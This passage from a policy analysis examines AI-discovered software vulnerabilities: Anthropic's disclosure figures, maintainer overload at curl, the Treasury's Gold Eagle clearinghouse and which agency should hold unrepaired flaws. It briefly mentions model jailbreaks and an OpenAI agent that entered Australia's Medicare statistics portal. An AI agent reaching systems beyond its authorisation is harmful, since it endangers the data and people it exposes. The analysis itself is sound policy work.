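| Confirmed by human reviewers | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The share of reported flaws that have been patched has doubled, but the number without a known patch has roughly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 150 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to patch the remaining flaws, even if Anthropic reported no more.

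In May Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Many reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers had before publication, some maintainers had fixed flaws without announcing it, and open-source maintainers were overloaded. The first reason is now much weaker. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of those early reports had no recorded patch more than five months later. Some of the reports without a patch may have been duplicates or described flaws that the maintainer saw no need to fix. Overload explains more of the low number, as several maintainers told Anthropic they were short of capacity, and some asked it to report more slowly.

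Many findings are also delayed at Anthropic. By November, six outside security firms had reviewed about one in six of the possible flaws. The dashboard shows that only 1,862 of the 6,009 flaws they confirmed had been reported after review. Another 3,225 reports went to maintainers without that review, sometimes because the maintainers had asked for all the findings. Anthropic acknowledges that it is holding many confirmed flaws because it lacks the capacity to report them. A rule that laboratories must send each finding as soon as it is confirmed would therefore also require them to hire more people.

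Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and security writer, thought there was "something fishy about the data". In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he found it weird that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws, and objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without seeing the details. Overload and the 90-day wait explain much of what puzzled him in June, but he was right to distrust the totals. Anthropic lowered three of them in November, including the number of reports, after discovering that many reported findings duplicated its other findings (*About this dashboard*, 2026).

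Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings does not match the dashboard either. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 fixes in the ledger, 15 more than in September. Over about the same period, the dashboard's count of patches rose by 208 from the 421 reported in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). Patrick Garrity, who wrote both analyses for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, calls 217 fixes out of 37,966 findings a staggering failure, but that comparison is too harsh because most of the findings never reached a maintainer. He has also traced 442 CVE entries to Anthropic, which suggests that the ledger is incomplete. Still, by either the ledger's count or the dashboard's, far fewer vulnerabilities have been fixed than reported.

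### An illustration of a queue

In this invented example, a clearinghouse receives 500 reports a week and its analysts can check 400. The backlog grows by 100 a week and reaches 1,200 after 12 weeks. If the analysts take reports in order of arrival, a report that arrives at that point waits three weeks. The next table shows what happens over another 12 weeks if the clearinghouse then changes something.

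| Change after week 12 | Distinct reports per week | Checks per week | Backlog at week 24 | Wait for a new report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 400 | 2,400 | 6 weeks |
| Software removes the one new report in five that is a duplicate | 400 | 400 | 1,200 | 3 weeks |
| More analysts | 500 | 500 | 1,200 | 2.4 weeks |
| Both | 400 | 500 | 0 | None |

Either change alone stops the backlog from growing, but clearing it takes both. One duplicate in every five reports is realistic, since VulnCheck found about 1,654 duplicates among the 7,349 entries in Anthropic's ledger, or 23%. Several laboratories searching the same libraries would probably produce more duplicates.

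Faster reporting helps even when analysts cannot keep up. If the laboratories held their findings for 12 weeks and then sent all 6,000 at once, a finding would wait an average of six weeks at the laboratory and another seven and a half at the clearinghouse. With continuous reporting, the same findings would wait about a week and a half on average, because analysts could start on the first day. The real saving would be smaller, since analysts would have had other reports to check while the laboratories held their findings.

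Analysts could also take urgent reports first. If 25 of the 500 were urgent, these would hardly wait, even with 1,200 others in the queue, and the rest would wait 3.2 weeks instead of three. But after checking, each confirmed flaw joins a second queue at the maintainer, which a faster clearinghouse may only lengthen.

### Analysts, databases and maintainers

The CERT Coordination Center does not appear to have published how many analysts it has or how many reports they can check in a week, so outsiders can't do this calculation with real figures. Moussouris thinks the center has too few analysts for Gold Eagle. Cybersecurity Dive reported that without more money, submissions could wait weeks or months for review.

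The center may soon get more work from Anthropic. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, which sets new timelines for reports from January 2027, Anthropic will aim to refer a finding to an outside coordinator if the maintainer does not respond within 15 days. As of November, maintainers had not acknowledged 1,452 of Anthropic's reports, more than a quarter of the total. Even a fraction of these would be a heavy load for the center's team, which is already understaffed.

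The public catalogues of flaws are under similar strain. Epoch AI, a research institute, found more than 3.5 times as many high- and critical-severity CVE entries in June 2026 as in any month before Anthropic announced Mythos. In American Banker's *A cyberdefense 'pillar' for banks faces 'existential crisis'* (2026), Madison Ficorilli, a security manager at the code-hosting site GitHub, said that cleaning up CVE data takes five to eight times as long as it used to because submissions are so poor. The CVE catalogue's funding is also fragile. In April 2025 MITRE, the nonprofit that runs it, warned that federal money would run out the next day, and CISA extended the contract at the last minute.

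Many companies' security tools use the severity scores and lists of affected products that NIST's National Vulnerability Database adds to CVE entries. The database was already behind on this work in 2024, well before the surge of AI-discovered flaws. A hospital whose scanner relies on the database may therefore miss a flaw that has had a CVE number for weeks.

Maintainers have the least capacity of all. Maintainers of projects on GitHub received about 5,200 private vulnerability reports in the first 24 days of March 2026, eight times the usual number. The best-documented case is curl, a free program and library for transferring data, with an estimated 30 billion installations, including some in cars and medical devices. *curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026) describes reports arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, or more than one a day. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder, has to verify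 each claim, judge its importance, write a patch, work out when the flaw entered the code, draft an advisory and correspond with the finder. He works on curl full time, which most maintainers cannot do, and was still worried that his team would burn out.

The project then stopped accepting vulnerability reports by any route for the whole of July, as Stenberg (2026) had announced in *curl summer of bliss*. A laboratory that confirmed a flaw in curl on 2 July would have had to wait 32 days for the form to reopen. In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) called the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while. He had feared an avalanche of reports in August, but in his weekly email of 8 August he counted only seven since the reopening, one of them a confirmed flaw of low severity (Stenberg, 2026). Perhaps some finders gave up, or many of the reports that usually arrive are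 not worth saving for a month.

Even an overloaded project can speed up its work to fix a serious flaw. The curl project brought its October release forward by a few weeks after one report of what *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) calls a rather significant flaw. The release also fixed 21 less serious flaws, so users got those repairs early too.

Since 26 October, curl has asked people who find low- and medium-severity flaws to report them publicly. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly more time, but he hopes that outsiders will help with the work. More than 90% of recent submissions were below high severity. A confidential federal channel would therefore add little for most flaws in curl, because CISA can read about them on the project's public page as soon as everyone else can.

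### Early warnings, AI-written patches and ranking

Supporters of faster reporting have a good answer to Moussouris when operators can protect themselves without a patch. Suppose a file-transfer program has a flaw in a feature that few people use. A hospital that learns of the flaw can switch the feature off that afternoon, or let only its own computers reach the program, even if the maintainer takes months to release a patch. Attackers often exploit flaws before a patch exists, so acting on an early warning may be the only defense available.

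But the hospital needs staff to act on the warning. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Infosecurity Magazine that every security team he had worked with already had more repair work than it could finish. He added that federal agencies are missing deadlines for fixing flaws in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, which has more than 1,600 entries. If CISA warned hospitals about every flaw a laboratory found, hospitals would soon stop reading the warnings. A few warnings a month, each with a precise instruction, would be much more useful.

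AI can do some of the repair work too. Anthropic reported in May that customers had used one of its models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. It said this was faster than open-source patching largely because the companies were fixing their own code. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos. In November Anthropic said it had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), though an "issue" may be much smaller than a vulnerability. These are mostly Anthropic's own figures, but they fit the view that repair is quick where one organisation owns the code and pays the people who fix it.

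In open-source projects, AI saves less of the maintainer's time. On 5 November Anthropic sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities from a scanning service that the project had joined. The maintainers reached these verdicts, which Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, published:

- 5 were vulnerabilities, all of low severity;
- 36 were ordinary bugs;
- 3 were not bugs;
- 1 was completely wrong, and the suggested change would have introduced the flaw it warned about.

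Some of the suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. The 11% confirmation rate is far below the 94% on Anthropic's dashboard, but the two are not directly comparable. The dashboard's rate covers findings that outside firms reviewed, and it includes duplicates and flaws that a maintainer is unlikely to fix. Experts have also examined curl far more closely than most projects, so the easy flaws are gone. Still, the result shows that a model can correctly identify a bug but misjudge how urgently it needs fixing.

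Anthropic is putting $35 million in credits for its models into a fund for open-source security, including patching, according to The Next Web (2026). These credits do not pay maintainers' wages. A scanning offer announced at the same time still requires a person to review and approve every patch.

Ranking saves effort by letting people leave most of the list for later, but experts disagree about who should do the ranking. Moussouris objects that organisations need to patch flaws in different orders. Suppose one flaw lets an attacker crash a program, and another lets an attacker copy its data. A hospital that uses the program to run infusion pumps will want to fix the crash flaw first, while a bank that keeps customer records in it may start with the one that exposes data. Gunter Ollmann of Cobalt also thinks people who know what a system does have to decide what to fix first.

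The argument against a central ranking applies to operators, who install patches. A maintainer writes one patch for everybody and has to choose a single order for fixing flaws anyway. Maintainers would benefit from knowing which flaws attackers are already using and which products contain their code, and the government is well placed to find out both. A central ranking therefore makes more sense for maintainers than for operators.

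Prioritizing reports by severity would require better ratings than the models now provide. According to Garrity, among findings that both had rated, Anthropic's Claude model classed 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers classed only 51.3% that way. Ratings that put nine-tenths of findings in the top categories are little help in deciding what to fix first. Maintainers' ratings are not neutral either. For example, curl has raised its threshold for calling something a vulnerability, partly to reduce its workload.

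### Where speed matters most

Fast reports matter most when an attack is in progress, because recipients can warn the next victim, block a server or close an account without waiting for a maintainer. Anthropic's new disclosure policy also treats flaws under attack differently. The company will agree a pace with maintainers before sending them large numbers of findings, except for flaws that attackers are exploiting, which it aims to disclose within seven days. The normal limits will be 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 days for the rest.

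Fast reporting also helps when a weakness is in a laboratory's own model and the laboratory can repair it on its own servers, as OpenAI did within one business day after CAISI's report in 2025. In such cases an outside evaluator should tell the laboratory at once. When the laboratory finds the weakness itself, a fast report to CAISI mainly helps rivals whose models may have the same weakness. But if the laboratory can only partly block a jailbreak, the evaluator may need to know about it for months.

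For flaws in ordinary software, the benefit of faster reports depends on who maintains the code. A company with paid engineers can act on a report quickly. The Next Web reports that Oracle has already moved from quarterly to monthly patches. A serious flaw in a busy open-source project is also worth reporting immediately, as curl's early release shows. The project could receive reports of low-severity flaws in batches, at a pace it has agreed to, without much harm.

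Faster reports help least with neglected code. If a library's only maintainer left two years ago, a report will go unanswered whether it arrives in an hour or in three months. A federal agency could still use the extra time to warn operators, if it knows which of them run the library. To get the flaw repaired, someone would have to assign an engineer to it, as Akrites has promised to do for important unmaintained packages.

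## Which agency can be trusted with unrepaired flaws

Repairs often take months, so an agency that learns of flaws as soon as laboratories confirm them will know about many that attackers could still use. Before reporting a flaw, a laboratory will want to know whether the agency can keep the details safe, has people who can act on them, and might use them for something other than repair.

| | Treasury | CISA | NSA | CAISI |
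|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal mandate | Forms the clearinghouse under Executive Order 14409 | Defends civilian networks and receives threat information under acts of Congress | Gathers signals intelligence; leads classified model tests under the order | Tests models under voluntary agreements |
| Technical staff | Little experience of coordinating repairs | 2,389 employees of all kinds in December 2025, now hiring | Many specialists, numbers secret | Small staff that borrows experts from other agencies |
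| Access to secrets | Has its own intelligence office | Has access, but recruits wait for clearance | Collects much of the intelligence itself | Takes part in some classified tests |
| Standing with researchers | Few relationships | Long relationships, weakened by staff cuts | Respected skill, but it also uses flaws to spy | Works closely with five AI developers |
| Power over companies that report | Supervises national banks through one of its bureaus | Very little until the incident-reporting rule takes effect | Its director decides which models are covered | None, though its parent department runs export controls |

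CISA is the agency best suited to receive software flaws. Congress gave it that job, it already works with software makers, and it has little power to punish a company that reports. CAISI also has little power to punish, which makes it well suited to receive model weaknesses. The NSA probably knows the most about attackers, but a laboratory has more reason to worry that the NSA might use a flaw for something other than repair.

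### The dispute over the Treasury's lead

The Treasury nevertheless houses Gold Eagle, apparently mainly because of the banks. Cybersecurity Dive noted that large banks were early users of Mythos. At the launch, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of safeguarding financial institutions, according to the White House, and K&L Gates took the department's statements as a sign that finance would come first. Finance is a sensible place to start because banks have money and large security teams, and they are used to sending the Treasury confidential reports.

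The experts Cybersecurity Dive interviewed thought the Treasury lacked the expertise to run a clearinghouse. Katie Moussouris said that researchers, maintainers and software makers have spent decades building trust with the CERT Coordination Center and have working relationships with CISA, while the "Treasury has neither the coordination mission nor those relationships".

Gold Eagle's use of VINCE partly answers her, because maintainers will mostly deal with people they already know. The Treasury's leadership has more effect on priorities and funding. A department that puts banks first may be slow to see why a flaw in a water pump's controller is urgent. The Congressional Research Service also notes that the Treasury did not specifically request money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

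Banks have a further reason for caution. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is a Treasury bureau. Its head told Congress in December that it uses the department's cybersecurity resources, according to FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (2026). A national bank that reports an unrepaired flaw to Gold Eagle therefore reports it to the department where its examiner works, although the 2015 Sharing Act limits what regulators may do with the report.

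Alex Stamos would give the work back to CISA. The Treasury could remain the contact for banks, and CISA would decide which flaws matter most across all industries. The main obstacle is that CISA has lost so many people.

### CISA's staff and CAISI's footing

CISA's staff fell 28% in 2025, from about 3,300 in January to 2,389 in December, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Ask GAO to Examine CISA Staffing Cuts*. Nick Andersen, the acting director, told Congress in March 2026 that more employees had left during a shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security, but he gave no new figure.

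The administration's budget proposal for 2027 would have cut CISA's funding by about $700 million and eliminated some 900 more jobs. ITPro's *US lawmakers say CISA cuts raise ‘serious concerns’* reports that the White House wanted the agency to return to defending federal networks and working with infrastructure operators. The White House also accused CISA of having acted "as a hub in the Censorship Industrial Complex", referring to its earlier work on misinformation. The administration changed direction in June, when the Secretary of Homeland Security, Markwayne Mullin, said he wanted to recruit about 600 people. By 25 November CISA had added more than 200 people and expected to add more than 400 others in the following months, according to MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push*.

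Adding 600 people to the December 2025 total would give CISA about 2,990 employees, some 300 fewer than in January 2025, even if nobody had left since December. New recruits also can't immediately replace the experienced staff the agency lost. Virtually all of CISA's senior officials had gone, according to an internal memo first reported by Axios and cited in International Business Times UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*. A maintainer who once phoned a contact at CISA about a dangerous flaw may no longer know anyone there.

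CAISI is much smaller than CISA. Its annual budget is $10 million, and the proposed cut to CISA was 70 times that. Its legal basis is also weaker, because no act of Congress appears to have established it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the center in 2025, and a successor could presumably close it in the same way. A laboratory that gives CAISI a list of jailbreaks should therefore ask who would inherit the list if CAISI closed. CAISI could promise in its agreements to destroy or return the material in that case.

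### What Jay Clayton's appointment changed

On 4 October 2026 Trump chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead the Super Intelligence Force. Clayton is a lawyer who once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) lists the other members as the Pentagon's research chief and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks, its opportunities and the government's role, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, so the report is due around 1 February 2027.

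The appointment itself changed little for a laboratory with a flaw to report, because the administration does not appear to have moved Gold Eagle or CAISI into the force.

Clayton's role grew in November, after Trump removed Sean Cairncross as National Cyber Director. Townhall's *How the White House Is Leveling Up Cybersecurity Efforts* (2026) reports that Clayton is filling in until the Senate considers the nominee, Kirsten Davies, who is the Pentagon's chief information officer. For now, departments must consult Clayton on the clearinghouse and on covered models, and Clayton also oversees the country's intelligence agencies.

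This could help defenders, because Clayton can ask those agencies which flaws foreign hackers are using. It will also worry anyone who suspects the government would rather exploit a flaw than repair it. The White House plans to merge the National Cyber Director's office into a new structure under the National Security Council and the Homeland Security Council, but EdexLive's *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring* reports that the White House gave no completion date.

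### The danger of a single store

A clearinghouse saves work by bringing reports together, which also makes it worth attacking. Moussouris asked in Luta Security's post why anyone would hack a thousand organisations "when you can hit one bug jackpot". The Congressional Research Service has a similar concern about federal systems that hold model details and threat data together. Breaking into one software company gives a thief the flaws in that company's products, but copying the clearinghouse's files could give a thief working attacks on hospitals, banks and power stations at once, and the thief might use them for weeks before anyone noticed.

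Records of unrepaired flaws are already somewhat concentrated. By November, Anthropic had reported more than 4,000 flaws that still had no known patch, and Athena and the CERT Coordination Center have their own collections. The government would hold another copy, and because its file would combine the laboratories' records, it would be more valuable than any one laboratory's.

The candidate agencies' own security records give cause for concern. CISA's cloud keys sat in a public repository for six months, according to Luta Security. In December 2024 the Treasury learned that intruders had used a key stolen from a software supplier, BeyondTrust, to enter several workstations and reach unclassified documents. The department attributed the attack to a Chinese state-sponsored group, according to Israel National News' *Major incident*, which relayed a CNN report. The NSA had a far more dangerous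 leak in 2017, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools widely attributed to the agency. Within weeks, criminals had used one of them in WannaCry, an attack that disrupted British hospitals.

The breach discussed in Congress on 1 December 2026 also involved the Treasury. An intruder had entered some systems at the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that collects banks' reports of suspicious transactions. FinCEN announced the intrusion on 24 November and took some systems offline. CyberScoop reported that the FBI and CISA were helping to investigate, and that the bureau did not explain how the intruder got in, how long the intrusion lasted or whether anyone had taken or altered data.

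International Business Times UK's *US Treasury's FinCEN Investigates Unauthorised Access to Some Systems* (2026) reports that FinCEN extended filing deadlines that fell on or after 18 November. The extension suggests that the disruption began about six days before the announcement. Maxine Waters, the senior Democrat on the House Financial Services Committee, cited the breach at the committee's December hearing as a reason to doubt that the administration's regulators took cyber threats seriously.

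Nobody appears to have linked the breach to Gold Eagle, though the Treasury does not appear to have ruled out a connection. A link is unlikely given what is known, because FinCEN runs its own filing system and Gold Eagle sends its cases to VINCE. The breach still matters because FinCEN's job resembles the clearinghouse's. Companies send FinCEN sensitive reports through a government portal and rely on the Treasury to protect those reports.

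### Keeping less in the store

The simplest protection is to hold fewer details. For most reports, the agency could keep only a reference: the affected component, its severity, the date, contact information for the maker, and a cryptographic hash that proves which file the laboratory has. The laboratory would keep the description and the working attack, and send them only when an analyst needed them. Someone who stole the agency's records would learn that a certain library has a serious flaw, but not how to exploit it. Knowing that the flaw exists would still help an attacker with a good AI model.

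Gold Eagle cannot work from references alone, because it has to validate flaws and merge duplicates. Its analysts could receive the full file for a limited time and delete the technical details once they had checked the flaw and confirmed that the maker had a copy. Anthropic averaged about 150 reports a week between May and November. At that rate, the agency would hold about 7,800 files from that one company if it kept each for a year, compared with about 300 if it kept each for two weeks.

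The agency can also divide access. An analyst working on hospital software does not need files on power stations. The agency could store each working attack separately from the description of the flaw and require two people to approve the attack's release. Moussouris recommends strict access management, planning for a breach, and "zero trust", a design in which a system checks every request, even one from inside its own network. These measures take time, so urgent reports need a faster process that lets an analyst warn hospitals the same night instead of waiting until Monday for a second approval.

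CISA and the Treasury have published little about which of these safeguards Gold Eagle uses. They could publish the retention period and the number of people with full access. This would give laboratories something specific to assess without helping an attacker much.

### Whether the government must disclose a flaw

The US government sometimes keeps a flaw so that it can break into other countries' systems. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process is the procedure by which officials decide whether to tell the software maker or keep the flaw secret. "Equities" are the interests that different agencies have in the decision. Under the charter that the White House published in November 2017, a flaw goes through these steps:

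1. An agency submits a flaw that is newly discovered and not publicly known, with a recommendation, to a secretariat at the NSA.
2. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day.
3. Agencies with an interest have five business days to agree or object.
4. If they disagree, they have seven business days to find a compromise.
5. If they can't, a board drawn from about ten departments and agencies decides by majority vote.
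6. The board reviews a flaw it has kept every year until the government discloses it or the public learns of it.

A disputed flaw can therefore spend 13 business days in the process before the board votes. That delay was tolerable when officials considered a modest number of flaws, but it would not suit a channel carrying hundreds a week. Michael Daniel and Jason Healey argue in *After the Flood* (2026) that the process must change because of the coming flood of AI-discovered flaws.

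It is unclear whether a flaw that a laboratory reports to CISA has to go through the process. The charter's basic test is whether the flaw is new and secret, regardless of who found it, so an official could argue that it does. But a laboratory that uses coordinated disclosure reports a flaw so that the maker can fix it, and CISA's published procedure leads to repair and an advisory. The 2015 Sharing Act also lets the government use cyber threat indicators only for listed purposes. Spying abroad is not one of them, though an agency might try to justify it as preventing a serious threat.

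The question matters less if the laboratory tells the maker and the government at the same time, because the maker can then repair the flaw whatever officials decide, but it matters more if the maker does not answer. The most difficult case is a flaw that Gold Eagle finds with its own scans, because the government would then be the finder and the process would apply as usual.

Supporters of retention have a serious case, because spies who can read a hostile government's messages may learn of a planned attack in time to stop it. The Cipher Brief's opinion article *Anthropic Mythos* (2026) warns that intelligence agencies will lose sources, some of them possibly irreplaceable, as models find and companies patch long-hidden flaws. Morgan Adamski, a former senior NSA official, anticipated the debate when Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April, according to *IC Technology & Surveillance*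 (2026), a digest of news reports.

The usual objection to the government keeping a flaw unrepaired is that the flaw also exposes Americans. AI makes this objection stronger. Suppose outsiders have a 2% chance each month of finding a flaw that the government has kept. By the first annual review, there is about a 22% chance that somebody has found it. If better models raise the monthly chance to 10%, the chance by that review is about 72%, and an annual review is far too slow. The agencies' own models may also make it easier to replace a flaw they give up, which would reduce the value of keeping any particular one.

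The argument against retention is even stronger for flaws that laboratories report. If one laboratory discovered that the NSA had used its report to build a weapon, the others would probably stop sending reports before a patch was ready. The government would then lose early notice of hundreds of flaws for the sake of keeping one. The White House could prevent this with a short public rule that no agency may keep or exploit a flaw that reached the government through Gold Eagle, VINCE or CAISI. Agencies could still keep flaws they found independently if they could show that they found them before the report arrived.

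### What secrecy delays

Secrecy also delays information that both sides want to share. CISA's new staff may have to wait months to read classified reports. By September about 250 prospective recruits were waiting for clearance, according to International Business Times UK. Some of a laboratory's own engineers are foreign citizens, who cannot normally get a US clearance. If only two people at a laboratory may read a classified assessment of its model, they may not be able to tell the engineer who maintains the safeguards what to change.

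Findings about the government's own systems can stay hidden too. *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that tests with Mythos found flaws in these systems in June. If any of the flaws is in a commercial product, hospitals may be running the same product, and officials would have to tell its maker about the flaw without revealing which secret system contained it.

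A further problem is that many people who have to act on a warning are not American. Daniel Stenberg of curl lives in Sweden. If the NSA learned from a secret source that a foreign service was exploiting curl, it could not simply give him the intelligence report. The victim was also foreign when the OpenAI agent entered Australia's Medicare statistics portal. A US agency that classified OpenAI's report of such an incident might need another office's permission before warning the Australians.

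Officials can reduce these delays by writing an unclassified version of a secret warning that contains only what the recipient has to do, such as "switch off this feature today". They can also leave a laboratory's report on an unclassified system and keep the government's secret information about it on a separate system, with a case number linking the two. If an analyst adds the secret information to the laboratory's file, the whole file may become classified, and the laboratory may have to wait for an official to review the file before it gets an answer. CISA and the NSA already work openly with British, Dutch and Japanese cyber authorities on disclosure guidance, so an unclassified channel could reach those countries without new institutions.

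### Reporting to a government that can act against the company

Anthropic had two serious disputes with the government in 2026, and both bear on whether a laboratory will report its own weaknesses.

Early in the year, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that might endanger military systems. The company had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon held that it should be free to use a model for any lawful purpose and that a private supplier should not have a veto over military decisions. The dispute did not involve vulnerability reports, but the NSA belongs to the Defense Department, so a laboratory's lawyers may ask whether a file of weaknesses sent to the NSA could be used against the laboratory in a later contract dispute. The 2015 Sharing Act restrains regulators,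 but it may not stop a department from using the file to decide what to buy.

In June, after the reported jailbreak, the administration cited security worries and made Anthropic take Claude Fable 5 and Mythos offline. It relaxed the order weeks later, according to The Record. If a public model would help anyone attack a hospital, officials have good reason to act before the company finishes a repair. But the administration has not published a full account of what it feared or why it relaxed the order, so outsiders cannot judge whether the danger justified withdrawing the models.

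These disputes did not end cooperation. *IC Technology & Surveillance* relays reports that Anthropic briefed the NSA, CISA and parts of the Defense Department on Mythos before announcing it, although the Pentagon had already designated the company a risk. The NSA was also reportedly using the model, according to Resilient Cyber. After the June withdrawal, Anthropic still said it would take part in Gold Eagle.

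Most of that cooperation, however, concerns flaws in other companies' software. A laboratory takes a much greater risk when it reports a jailbreak in its own model. Suppose the model earns $50 million a week. If the government withdrew it for three weeks, the laboratory would lose $150 million, so even a 2% risk of withdrawal gives a report an expected cost of $3 million. That is three times California's maximum penalty for failing to report a serious incident. The laboratory may still decide to report, because an outsider could find the same jailbreak and the government would then be less forgiving. But it has a reason to repair the jailbreak quietly first, and CAISI would lose the chance to test rival models in the meantime.

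CAISI could reduce this fear by adding three terms to its agreements. A report would go first to the testers, not to the officials who can order a withdrawal. Unless attackers were already using the weakness, the company would have a fixed period, perhaps 48 hours, to repair it before the government considered further action. If officials then suspended the model, they would tell the company in writing why they had done so and what it had to fix. CAISI could not promise all this alone, because the June order came from the administration, so the White House would have to agree to be bound by the terms.
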